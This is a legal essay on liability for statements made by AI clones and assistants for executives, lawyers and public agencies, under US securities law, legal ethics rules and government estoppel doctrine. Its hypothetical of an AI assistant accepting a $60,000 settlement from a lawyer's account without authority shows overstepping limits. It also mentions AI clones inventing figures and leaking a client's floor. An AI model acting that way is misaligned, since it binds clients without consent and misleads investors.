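The deadline starts when the official learns of the disclosure, not when the clone makes it. A human official who leaks something in a meeting was there and can report it, but a clone's leak may sit in a log unread for a month. Formally, the deadline wouldn't have started, but a company that let software talk to shareholders without ever checking its statements would have trouble showing good faith. Someone in investor relations should read the logs daily, with software flagging any chat about earnings or deals.

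Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, so investors can't sue under it. Failing to make a disclosure that only Regulation FD requires isn't by itself a violation of Rule 10b-5.

### Who makes the statement

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material fact, half-truths and fraudulent schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC and investors can bring cases under it. Taras Tymoshchuk, the software founder who warned that clients might see hidden avatars as fraud, also asked PYMNTS who would be responsible if an avatar gave inaccurate information in a financial report.

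In Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Investors therefore couldn't sue an investment adviser as the maker of a fund's allegedly misleading prospectuses. The adviser had helped prepare them, but the fund, a separate legal entity, had issued them. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker decides whether to use them.

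This fits scripted avatars easily. Sidhu's avatar told investors that the bank's 500 AI agents and custom chatbots were doing as much work as 15 employees. If that statement had been false, Sidhu would have been its maker, assuming he had the final say over the script, and so would the bank he was speaking for, but not the company that supplied the voice software.

A live clone fits Janus less well, because no human has authority over the content of a particular answer before it goes out. A court would probably resist reading Janus so literally that such an answer might have no maker, since the company controls whether the clone speaks at all and can restrict its topics. The answers also go out in the company's name, and the Court in Janus treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement. Whether the chief executive is also a maker may depend on who runs the clone. An executive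 who approved its instructions and reads its chats has much more control than one who lent the company old speeches and a photograph.

People who pass on a false statement can be liable without having made it. In Lorenzo v. SEC (2019), an investment banker emailed investors that a client had $10 million in "confirmed assets", using text his boss had supplied. He knew the client had recently reported total assets of less than $400,000. The Supreme Court held that he had taken part in a fraudulent scheme even if his boss was legally the maker of the statements. An investor-relations officer who forwards a clone's answer knowing it is false could be liable in the same way. An officer who knows the clone keeps giving shareholders an inflated figure, but leaves it running because the share price is rising, could be similarly liable.

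### When nobody chose the words

Even if the company made the statement, an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in the courts of appeals, a serious enough form of recklessness. Carelessness isn't enough, so a negligence claim like the one Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada would fail.

Courts already disagree about how to establish that a company had scienter, the state of mind required for securities fraud. Some look for a particular person who made or approved the statement and had that state of mind. Others will sometimes infer it from the statement itself. In a 2008 case about the telecoms company Tellabs, the judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that a court could infer scienter without identifying the guilty executive, because someone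 who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement.

That inference doesn't hold for a live clone, which can announce a million imaginary sales without anyone's approval. A court would need other evidence about the people around it, such as test results and logs. If a company's tests showed that the clone invented customer orders in 3% of its answers, and the managers launched it anyway because earnings season was about to start, that would be good evidence of recklessness. If the clone had answered 20,000 test questions correctly and then invented one contract, recklessness would be hard to show.

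In the second case, an investor who bought shares because of the imaginary contract would probably have no claim under Rule 10b-5. This is quite harsh on the investor, since the company chose the software and presented it as the chief executive's double. But the company is protected only while nobody there knows about the answer. Once an officer has read it and decided to leave it uncorrected, a court can examine that officer's state of mind.

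### Opinions the executive never held

Clones tend to give opinions, and executives generally have more legal protection for opinions than for statements of fact. But in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "I think our sales are strong because we won the Navy contract" when there is no contract. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* concerned the documents companies file when they offer securities, but several courts of appeals have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

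Suppose a clone writes "I think demand will hold up next year" in the chief executive's name. An investor would assume that the executive holds this view and has looked at recent orders. If the clone inferred it from a speech she gave 18 months ago, both assumptions may be false. Adding "I think" doesn't make the sentence safer and may make it less safe, because it presents the clone's inference as the executive's own judgment.

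Opinions written by people are easier to defend than a clone's. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* suggests that companies present the risk warnings in their annual reports as opinions, in line with *Omnicare*. Those warnings can reflect a judgment that people at the company made. To get the same protection for a clone, the company would need to limit it to opinions the executive has recently expressed in public and have it give the date, as in "In the August call, she expected demand to hold up."

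### "No comment"

Declining to comment is often the safest answer. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), shareholders who had sold their stock before a merger sued the company, Basic, because it had publicly denied merger talks three times while holding them. The Supreme Court held that preliminary talks can be material, depending on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. Basic could have kept quiet, since silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. The Court added that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence.

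It also recognised that declining selectively can reveal the talks, so a clone must decline every question about mergers.

An AI that declines to comment on an executive's behalf must also add nothing further. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on untrue and misleading statements, but a half-truth can. The AI can therefore say "I can't comment on mergers," but if the company is about to sell itself, it can't add "but honestly it's business as usual here." Chat software is rather prone to adding this kind of reassurance.

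### Forecasts and the safe harbour

According to FindLaw's *It's Your Call*, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 to encourage companies to publish forecasts. The Act gives companies a "safe harbour" from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. The protection doesn't apply in some situations, such as initial public offerings, or to actions brought by the SEC.

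The company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and attaching meaningful warnings about what could cause actual results to differ. Pomerantz (2026), a law firm that sues companies on behalf of investors, stresses that boilerplate warnings don't suffice. The warning for an oral forecast can be fairly short. The speaker must identify the forecast as forward-looking, say that actual results could differ materially, and name a readily available document that properly describes the risks. Earnings calls therefore usually open with a statement that refers to the annual report.

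A clone that talks could play that paragraph before it takes questions. It is less certain that this would cover a forecast made 40 minutes into a rambling private chat, so the clone should repeat the warning with each forecast. A clone that types can't count on the shortcut for oral statements, so it should put its warnings next to the forecast.

The second route depends on what executives knew. If a company makes a forecast without adequate warnings, a private investor can win only by proving that an executive officer made or approved it with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading; recklessness isn't enough. Suppose a clone tells a shareholder, "Sales will grow 10% next year," with no warning. If no executive officer saw the sentence, the investor can't easily prove approval, let alone knowledge. The company may therefore be better protected against private suits if its executives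 don't supervise the clone.

I doubt Congress had AI clones in mind when it created the safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. An investor could argue that an officer who launched the clone to discuss forecasts had approved its forecasts in general. But the investor would also have to show that the officer knew this particular forecast was false, and general approval doesn't prove that. The safe harbour doesn't bind the SEC, so it would be unwise for a company to deliberately avoid checking what the clone says. A company can get more dependable protection by limiting the clone to published forecasts and their original warnings.

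The safe harbour also doesn't cover present facts. In "Sales will grow 10% because our largest customer renewed yesterday", it covers the forecast but not the claim that the customer renewed.

### Certifications and corrections

Executives must make some statements to investors personally. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. An SEC rule bars them from having anyone else sign for them under a power of attorney. Under a related criminal provision, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

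A delegate can compare the draft report with the accounts and list inconsistencies for the officer. But it can't review the report in her place, even by writing a good summary of the 200 pages.

Officers don't certify what they say on earnings calls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed reporting changes titled "Semiannual Reporting". Atkins (2026), the SEC's chairman, noted that the proposal wouldn't affect how often companies hold calls, which each company decides for itself. If companies start filing certified reports twice a year instead of four times, investors will depend more on uncertified answers in between, and a clone could give those answers every day.

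When a company discovers that a statement was false when made, courts generally recognise a duty to correct it if it's material and investors may still be relying on it. They are much less willing to require a company to update a statement that was true when made but has since gone out of date. Correcting a clone's false statement can also leak confidential information. Suppose the clone told one fund manager that orders had risen 8% in the quarter, when the true, unpublished figure was 3%. If an employee writes back, "Sorry, it's actually 3%," the company has corrected the error but given one investor the unpublished figure.

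The employee could instead write that the clone had no basis for its figure and that the company hasn't published one. Even that may reveal something important, since the fund manager now knows that 8% is wrong. If the error was material, the company should publish the correction to everyone at once.

### What regulators have done so far

Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington (2026), of the law firm Mayer Brown, explain that the SEC had adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for issuers and was applying its ordinary standards on materiality and misleading statements. Their main concern is "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do. Investors are suing over similar claims. Law360 (2026) counts seven AI-related securities cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025.

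Those cases mostly concern companies' statements about AI, not statements AI makes on their behalf. In autumn 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said the agency was reviewing AI companies' disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers were looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI. That might include a company that hid its use of an avatar from investors, but no such case appears to have become public by early December.

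On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on using AI in financial reporting. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the statement's subtitle as "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", which fits the SEC's general approach. Hohl's statement is about companies' accounts, so it's unlikely to settle who makes a clone's statements.

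European law would be harder on a careless company. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a security if they knew, or should have known, that the information was false or misleading. The UK kept this rule after Brexit. A regulator could therefore pursue a company that should have caught its clone's errors in testing, without proving that anyone was reckless. National law determines how far investors could also recover their losses.

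### "Are you still on track for guidance?"

Suppose a manufacturer issued guidance in February, forecasting that it would earn between $2.00 and $2.20 a share for the year. On 10 December, a fund manager who holds its shares opens a private chat with the chief executive's clone and asks, "Are you still on track for guidance?"

Three weeks before the end of the year, "yes" tells the fund manager how the year has gone, even though the forecast is already public. The SEC warned in 2000 that privately telling an analyst to expect earnings "even the same as" analysts' forecasts would probably violate Regulation FD. SEC staff have since explained that a company can sometimes confirm its own earlier forecast privately, depending partly on how much time has passed. They also treat "we haven't changed it" and "we're still comfortable with it" as confirmations.

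In November 2002, about six weeks before the end of the year, an analyst at a private meeting asked Flowserve, a maker of pumps and valves, about its guidance. Company policy was to reply that guidance was valid only on the date the company gave it, but the chief executive reaffirmed it. An analyst reported this to clients, and the share price rose about 6%. In 2005 Flowserve paid $350,000 and the chief executive paid $50,000 to settle the resulting SEC charges.

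"Yes" may also be false, for example if the clone has only the February documents and the company is now heading for $1.60 because a large customer cancelled in November. Whether the fund manager can win under Rule 10b-5 depends on who at the company knew what the clone was telling people. The safe harbour might apply, because federal appeals courts have treated "on track" as part of a forecast in cases involving Avaya and Tesla. But the clone gave no warning, so the company would have to rely on its executives' ignorance.

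"No" would be an obvious leak. "I can't discuss that" is safe only if the clone gives the same answer in good years, since otherwise the fund manager will start selling. A better reply would be:

> I'm an AI system, and I can only share information the company has published. As of 12 February, it forecast earnings of $2.00 to $2.20 a share for this year. I can't confirm or update that forecast or comment on current trading, and I give this answer whatever the current position is. The forecast and its risk warnings are in the February earnings release, and the company will publish any update to all investors at the same time.

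The clone doesn't use the chief executive's "I" in this answer, because the fund manager might otherwise think the chief executive had considered the question that morning. The company should store the answer as fixed text and have separate software send it whenever someone asks about guidance, so that the model can't add "but we're really excited about the fourth quarter". The software should send the same text in response to rewordings such as "Should I be worried about December?" The company would need to change the text as soon as it published a new forecast.

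A public earnings call avoids the selective-disclosure problem because everyone hears the answer at the same time. The company can reaffirm its guidance there, with the usual warnings, as long as someone who has seen the latest figures decides to. On the Customers Bancorp call, that person was apparently McCollom. He reaffirmed the bank's forecast of 7% to 11% growth in net interest income for 2026, according to the automated summary in MarketBeat's *Customers Bancorp Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

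## Lawyers, settlements and courts

When a lawyer has an AI system answer the other side's emails, the AI's authority comes from the client through the lawyer. The lawyer is an agent in the full legal sense, which the AI isn't. The lawyer can't give the AI more authority than the client gave the lawyer. If an injured woman has told her lawyer to refuse any settlement under $80,000, the lawyer can't authorise the AI to accept $60,000.

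Lawyers also answer to a professional regulator, which can discipline a lawyer over an AI's email even if the email forms a valid contract. It helps to consider separately whether the email is binding and whether the lawyer broke professional rules.

### The duties a lawyer keeps

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which have force only where a state adopts them. Four of them matter most for an AI that speaks for a client:

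- Rule 1.2 leaves the decision whether to settle to the client.
- Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to keep the client informed, which includes promptly passing on settlement offers.
- Rule 4.1 forbids the lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else.
- Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer who uses nonlawyers' help to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct fits the lawyer's own duties.

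The client can decide about a settlement in advance. If she says on Monday to take anything over $70,000, her lawyer may accept $72,000 on Tuesday without calling her, though she can withdraw that permission at any time.

Rule 5.3 fits software awkwardly, for the same reason that agency law does. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out that Oregon applies the rule to the company providing the AI and doesn't treat the AI as the lawyer's assistant. A lawyer can question the company about its testing and security, but the company won't be reading the AI's emails. California's bar bases a duty to supervise the software on the lawyer's duty of competence, which seems sounder.

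The American Bar Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Lawyers may use such tools, but may not let them advise clients or negotiate claims without supervision. They should also consult the client if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, for example when they use it to predict the outcome of a trial. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* likewise states that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible.

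Bar associations have since begun to address AI that acts by itself. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must not let such AI give legal advice or act "in a representative capacity" without meaningful supervision and review. A committee of the same bar has proposed adding AI duties to the conduct rules, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that California is one of the first states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI by statute. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on client authority and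 on AI systems "authorized to act".

Florida may set the strictest limits on AI agents in legal work. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December, and a final vote was likely in the spring.

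A lawyer who reads and approves every message before it goes out should satisfy both states, since the AI is then drafting and the lawyer is negotiating. The states probably differ on an AI that makes its own offers within a range the lawyer has set. California's guidance leaves some room for that if the supervision is meaningful, while Florida's draft appears to leave none. A flat ban is easy to follow, but it has a drawback in disputes too small to justify a lawyer's fee, such as a $900 claim over a scratched floor. For larger claims, the ban looks sensible at present because a lawyer has a duty to keep the client's limit secret, and in Liu's tests some models revealed their principal's limit to the other side in most of their negotiations.

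An AI can also commit the lawyer. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of a system meant to turn a website visitor into a client, which might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer could owe duties to a stranger. The bar advises having a lawyer approve anything such a system does on its own.

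### Settlements the client never approved

Lawyers settled cases against their clients' wishes long before software could do so, and American courts disagree about who should bear the resulting loss.

Carlton Hallock and Seeley Phillips bought 67.7 acres near the site of a planned dam in New York, hoping to sell sand and gravel to its builders. The state took the land, and they sued. The state offered to return the land and let them keep the advance it had paid. They told their lawyer they didn't like that offer, but on the morning of the trial, 22 April 1975, the lawyer accepted it at a conference with the judge. Phillips was in the room and kept quiet. Hallock was ill and heard about it later that day. Neither objected for more than two months.

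In Hallock v. State of New York (1984), New York's highest court, in an opinion by Judge Kaye, held both clients to the settlement their lawyer had made. Hiring a lawyer doesn't by itself give the lawyer power to settle. But Hallock had let this lawyer run the case for five years and negotiate for him, and the lawyer had then appeared for him at a conference where court rules required lawyers to have authority to settle. The state could reasonably rely on the lawyer's apparent authority, so the clients' remedy was to sue their lawyer.

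California's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Blanton v. Womancare, Inc.* (1985). Harriette Blanton was suing a clinic where a medical student had allegedly perforated her uterus during an abortion. She would accept arbitration only if she could still have a full trial afterwards. Two days before trial, her lawyer agreed to binding arbitration with damages capped at $15,000. The agreement let the defence alone choose the arbitrator, from among lawyers who mainly defended malpractice cases. Blanton found out nearly three months later, objected at once and fired her lawyer. The arbitrator then ruled against her.

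Justice Grodin set the agreement and the award aside. A lawyer can make tactical choices for a client, such as whether to call a witness, but needs specific authority to settle a claim or give up substantial rights. Someone who makes such a deal with a lawyer has to find out whether the client agreed, and bears the risk if the client did not.

The two courts were closer on the law than these results suggest. Hallock and Phillips had their lawyer negotiate, and one of them watched him settle, whereas Blanton had only hired hers, and she objected immediately. The practical difference is that Kaye expected the client's side to reveal any limit on the lawyer's authority, while Grodin expected the other side to ask.

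New York courts have applied Hallock widely. In a case reported in NYPPL's *Determining if a settlement agreement is binding* (2023), the court found that the plaintiffs' lawyer had at least apparent authority to sign a settlement and that the plaintiffs had implicitly ratified it. The New York Appellate Digest reports another case in which lawyers hired by insurers bound the Infiniti defendants to an $8,875,000 judgment. One insurer couldn't pay its $5 million share, and the defendants had to cover whatever the insurers didn't.

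English law is closer to New York's. In Waugh v. H.B. Clifford & Sons (1982), the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor handling a lawsuit generally has apparent authority to settle it, so the other side needn't ask to see the client's instructions.

### "We accept"

An AI that handles a lawyer's inbox could cause the same dispute in a minute. Suppose a lawyer, Daniel Reyes, has been negotiating with a removal firm for a client who broke her wrist when the firm dropped her piano. At 4:40 p.m. on Tuesday, the removal firm's lawyer emails an offer of $60,000, open until 5 p.m. on Friday. At 4:41, the AI replies from Reyes's account, above his usual signature block, "We accept. Please send the papers." Reyes is in court, and his client hasn't seen the offer.

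Neither Reyes nor his software had actual authority to accept. If a court treats the AI as Reyes's instrument, the email counts as if he had written it himself. But to hold the client to the $60,000, the firm still has to show that she led it to believe Reyes could settle.

In California she probably isn't bound if she objects promptly, because hiring Reyes gave him no power to settle. She could also cite section 283 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Code of Civil Procedure Sections 283-286* (2005). Under that section, a lawyer binds a client in the steps of a lawsuit by an agreement filed with the clerk or entered in the court's minutes, "and not otherwise". Courts have made exceptions to that rule, so she shouldn't rely on it alone.

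She is at greater risk in New York because she let Reyes negotiate. An out-of-court settlement there must be in writing and "subscribed" by the party or the lawyer, under a rule quoted in a 2018 New York appellate decision. An automatic signature block can be enough. In Matter of Philadelphia Insurance Indemnity Co. v. Kendall (2021), a New York appeals court held that a lawyer who presses "send" intending to make or accept an offer need not retype their name. Reyes did not press "send", so a court might decide that switching on the software amounted to the same thing, or that nobody signed the email.

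Her best argument in New York may be the speed of the reply. The firm's belief that Reyes authorized the acceptance has to be reasonable, and an acceptance that arrives after one minute suggests that nobody asked her. The argument is weaker if Reyes had demanded $60,000 the week before, because the firm could assume that she had already approved the figure.

Reyes may have to pay someone whether or not his client is bound. If she is bound and can prove that she would otherwise have got $80,000, he could owe her $20,000. If she isn't bound, the firm might sue him for breach of his warranty of authority, though it will have lost little if he corrects the mistake before it acts on the email.

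He should therefore write to the firm's lawyer as soon as he finds out:

> Software sent the 4:41 p.m. message from my account without my review. My client has not seen your offer and has not authorised anyone to accept it, so there is no settlement. I am sending her the offer today. This message does not reject it, and I will reply before your Friday deadline.

The last sentence is there because rejecting an offer normally ends it, and the client may want the $60,000. Reyes must tell her about both the offer and the mistake. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell current clients about material errors. Reyes now has a personal interest in her saying yes, since her approval would ratify the deal and make his error harmless. He should explain this and suggest that she take independent advice. If anyone has told the court that the case is over, he needs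 to correct that. He should also stop the AI from sending messages on its own and keep its logs as evidence.

The AI could have avoided all of this with a duller reply:

> I'm an AI system that handles correspondence for Daniel Reyes. I have received your offer of $60,000, open until 5 p.m. on Friday, and forwarded it to him. I can't accept or reject settlement offers. Only Mr Reyes can do that, on his client's instructions.

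If the client had told Reyes beforehand to take anything over $55,000, the AI's acceptance would probably have bound her, because he would have had authority to settle at that price and the email counted as his. But he could still face discipline for leaving the negotiation to software, particularly in a state that adopts a rule like Florida's.

### Bluffing in a client's name

Rule 4.1 leaves lawyers room to bluff because it covers only statements of *material* fact. Todd, in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, quotes the official comment, under which negotiators ordinarily don't take certain statements as fact, including estimates of price or value and statements about what a party intends to accept as a settlement.

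The American Bar Association set out the limits in its Formal Opinion 06-439 of 2006. A plaintiff's side may insist that it won't settle for less than $200 when it would take $150. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a new benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in its summary of the opinion that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits and for settling a case without disclosing that the client had died. Lawyers still disagree about whether they ought to go as far as the rules allow, according to an article from the State Bar of Arizona.

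The opinion predates AI negotiators, and nothing in it stops a lawyer from sending a permitted bluff that an AI drafted. If Reyes approves the sentence "My client won't take less than $80,000", it is his bluff. A bluff that an AI sends without review is harder to defend. The exception depends on the shared understanding that lawyers posture. If the removal firm's lawyer knows that the message comes from software whose maker trains it not to lie, the lawyer may well take it literally. A disciplinary body could then find that the statement wasn't ordinary posturing. No reported decision appears to have tested this.

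The AI also has to distinguish bluffs from factual claims. "She won't take less than $80,000" is a permitted bluff, but "Her surgeon says she needs a second operation" is a statement of material fact and is lawful only if true. If the AI invents the operation, Reyes hasn't *knowingly* lied, so he may not have broken Rule 4.1, but he may have broken Rule 5.3 by supervising the AI badly. Once he has read the message, he can't let the firm settle based on it. An AI that negotiates on a schedule could also keep negotiating after its client has died.

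A bluff that is acceptable between lawyers can also be improper when made to a judge. In an earlier opinion, from 1993, the American Bar Association treated a party's real settlement limit as a material fact when a lawyer lies about it to a judge who is helping the parties settle. An AI that copies a lawful bluff from an email to opposing counsel into a message to the judge could turn it into misconduct.

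Leaving the bluffing to the human lawyer is safer. Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude should not make false statements to the other side, so a lawyer who uses it should expect it to bluff less than Rule 4.1 allows. Reyes can still give the AI an $80,000 floor that it can state truthfully, like the piano buyer's $850 ceiling.

### Jerome Dewald's avatar

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer, was due to argue an appeal in an employment dispute before five judges in New York. The court had given him permission to play a recorded video. *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) reports that the video showed an AI-generated young man, who began, "May it please the court." Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was Dewald's lawyer. "I generated that. That's not a real person," Dewald replied. She had the video switched off, told him that she didn't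 appreciate being misled, and let him argue in person.

Dewald later apologised. He had hoped the avatar would speak without his mumbling and stumbling. He had first tried to make one that looked like him, but couldn't finish it in time.

Manzanet-Daniels objected that Dewald hadn't told the court about the avatar when he applied to show a video. The objection is therefore a good warning about disclosure, but it isn't a ruling that courts must refuse every avatar. If Dewald had written the script, the avatar didn't commit him to anything he hadn't approved.

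A live AI advocate would be different because it would have to answer judges' questions. If a judge asks "Do you still rely on your second ground?", a careless "no" can permanently give up that ground. Grodin explained in Blanton that courts and opponents have to be able to rely on a lawyer's tactical decisions, even when the client objects in open court. An AI with a lawyer's powers could therefore bind a client more easily by conceding an argument than by accepting a settlement.

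No American state licenses software to argue in court. People may represent themselves, but anyone who speaks for someone else generally needs a licence. Companies usually have to appear through a lawyer, so a company couldn't send an avatar instead, even if it told the judge it was doing so. California's guidance forbids lawyers to let AI file documents autonomously, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. In January 2023 DoNotPay dropped a plan to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

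Outside court, the position is less clear because each state defines the practice of law differently. Texas exempts software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Elsewhere, someone who has her AI assistant write to a removal firm about a scratched floor is probably using a tool to do what she could do herself. If the assistant also explains her legal rights and chooses which claims to give up, a state might accuse the company behind it of practising law without a licence. Oregon's bar warns that lawyers too could be implicated in unauthorised practice if a chatbot on their firm's website offers legal advice.

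England has dealt with the problem by regulating the firm that uses the AI. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator required quality checks and safeguards for confidentiality and against conflicts of interest. The software may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The software needs the client's approval before it takes any step, so it cannot accept a debtor's offer to pay half until the client agrees.

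## Public officials and governments

If a government department's chatbot gets a benefit rule wrong, the citizen usually bears the loss, at least in the United States, whereas Air Canada had to pay when its chatbot got a refund rule wrong. Contracts signed by properly authorised officers bind governments, but people generally can't rely on an officer's apparent authority against the federal government, although they often can against a company. An official's power comes from statutes and regulations, which the law presumes everyone knows, and software that speaks for the official can't have more power than the official has.

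### Two Americans who trusted official advice

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945 the Merrills, Idaho farmers, applied for federal crop insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee, which acted for the government's insurance corporation, that they were reseeding winter wheat land on 400 of those acres. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay because a regulation excluded reseeded wheat. The regulation had been published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, seven weeks before the Merrills applied.

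The Court accepted that the Merrills had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that the official is exceeding their authority, even if the official doesn't know its limits. Edison's record company had to honour its booking agent's promise because the singers couldn't have known about the agent's instructions. The Merrills couldn't make that argument, since publication in the Federal Register counted as telling them.

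Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought this absurd. A farmer who kept up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops". He agreed that citizens should deal scrupulously with the government but saw no reason why the government should not owe them the same duty.

Charles Richmond, a Navy welder who had retired on a disability pension because of poor eyesight, drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist told him that he would lose it only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's pay two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, which was over the limit, and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

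In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to make the government pay Richmond benefits that a statute denied him. The majority held that under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a statute allows it. It also reasoned that if wrong advice could override a statute, officials who disliked a benefit cut could undo it by telling people it didn't apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a red herring, because Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and the dispute was only about the rules for paying them out.

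Jake Moffatt's negligent misrepresentation claim against Air Canada would have failed against a US federal agency. Congress lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

The Court also worried that if the government had to stand behind its employees' advice, it would give less advice, and poorer people would suffer most. An agency is less likely to stop giving advice when chatbots make it so cheap to provide. The Court also assumed that officials try conscientiously to get things right, and one can't assume that about software. But a chatbot might give the same wrong answer to 100,000 people, while a human official's mistake reaches only a few, so a rule that made every chatbot answer binding could cost the Treasury a great deal before anyone noticed.

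*Richmond* left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that didn't involve public money. Courts have sometimes barred convictions for conduct that a responsible official had told the defendant was legal. Congress can also provide a remedy. It has allowed the Social Security Administration to treat someone as having applied for benefits at the time if they didn't apply because "any officer or employee" of the agency misinformed them about their eligibility. A chatbot is neither, though a court might decide that the misinformation came from the staff who ran it. Congress could settle the point with a short amendment.

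### Legitimate expectation in England

English courts are more willing to hold public bodies to what they say. Pamela Coughlan was severely disabled in a road accident and had lived in hospital for years. In 1993 she agreed to move to a purpose-built home, Mardon House, because the health authority promised it would be her "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close it, citing financial reasons, according to *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal. The court held that the promise had created a legitimate expectation and that the authority hadn't shown a public interest strong enough to override it, according to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*.

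The doctrine binds public bodies to different degrees. Sometimes a public body only has to take its earlier statement into account before changing course, and sometimes it has to consult people first. In cases like Coughlan's, where it promised a real benefit to a few people, a court weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the reasons for breaking it. The person relying on the doctrine must show that the promise was clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification".

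Even a very clear promise may not be enough. Ministers repeatedly promised Geraldine Finucane a public inquiry into the murder of her husband, the Belfast solicitor Patrick Finucane, and later decided against one. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that the promise had been unequivocal, but that the government could depart from it for broad reasons of policy. (She did win a declaration that the state's investigations had fallen short of human rights law.)

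Tax advice is the closest match for a chatbot. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Davies) v HMRC* (2011), the tax authority (HMRC) accepted that its published booklet on tax residence bound it even where the booklet departed from the law. The taxpayers lost because the booklet didn't mean what they claimed. In a later case, described in RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd* (2019), HMRC's manual was clear but wrong, and the company still lost. It had taken its own specialist advice and couldn't show that it had relied much on the manual, so applying the correct law wasn't unfair enough to bind HMRC to the manual.

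HMRC's staff guidance, *ADML1300*, sets six tests for when incorrect advice binds HMRC. The customer must have made plain both that they wanted fully considered advice and what it was for, and must have given all the relevant facts. The advice must have been clear and unqualified. The customer must have acted on it and stand to lose from having done so, and correcting the mistake must be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power.

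A typical chat would fail at least two of these tests. People type "do I pay tax on this?" without explaining how they'll use the answer, and nearly every official chatbot qualifies its answers. An English citizen therefore has a better chance than Richmond had of holding the state to a considered letter, but not a much better chance of holding it to a chatbot's answer.

### Who bears the loss

A company usually loses money when its delegate offers too generous a refund, so it has a reason to fix the software. When an official's delegate makes the same mistake, the agency can often refuse to pay, and the listener loses whatever they spent or gave up because of the answer.

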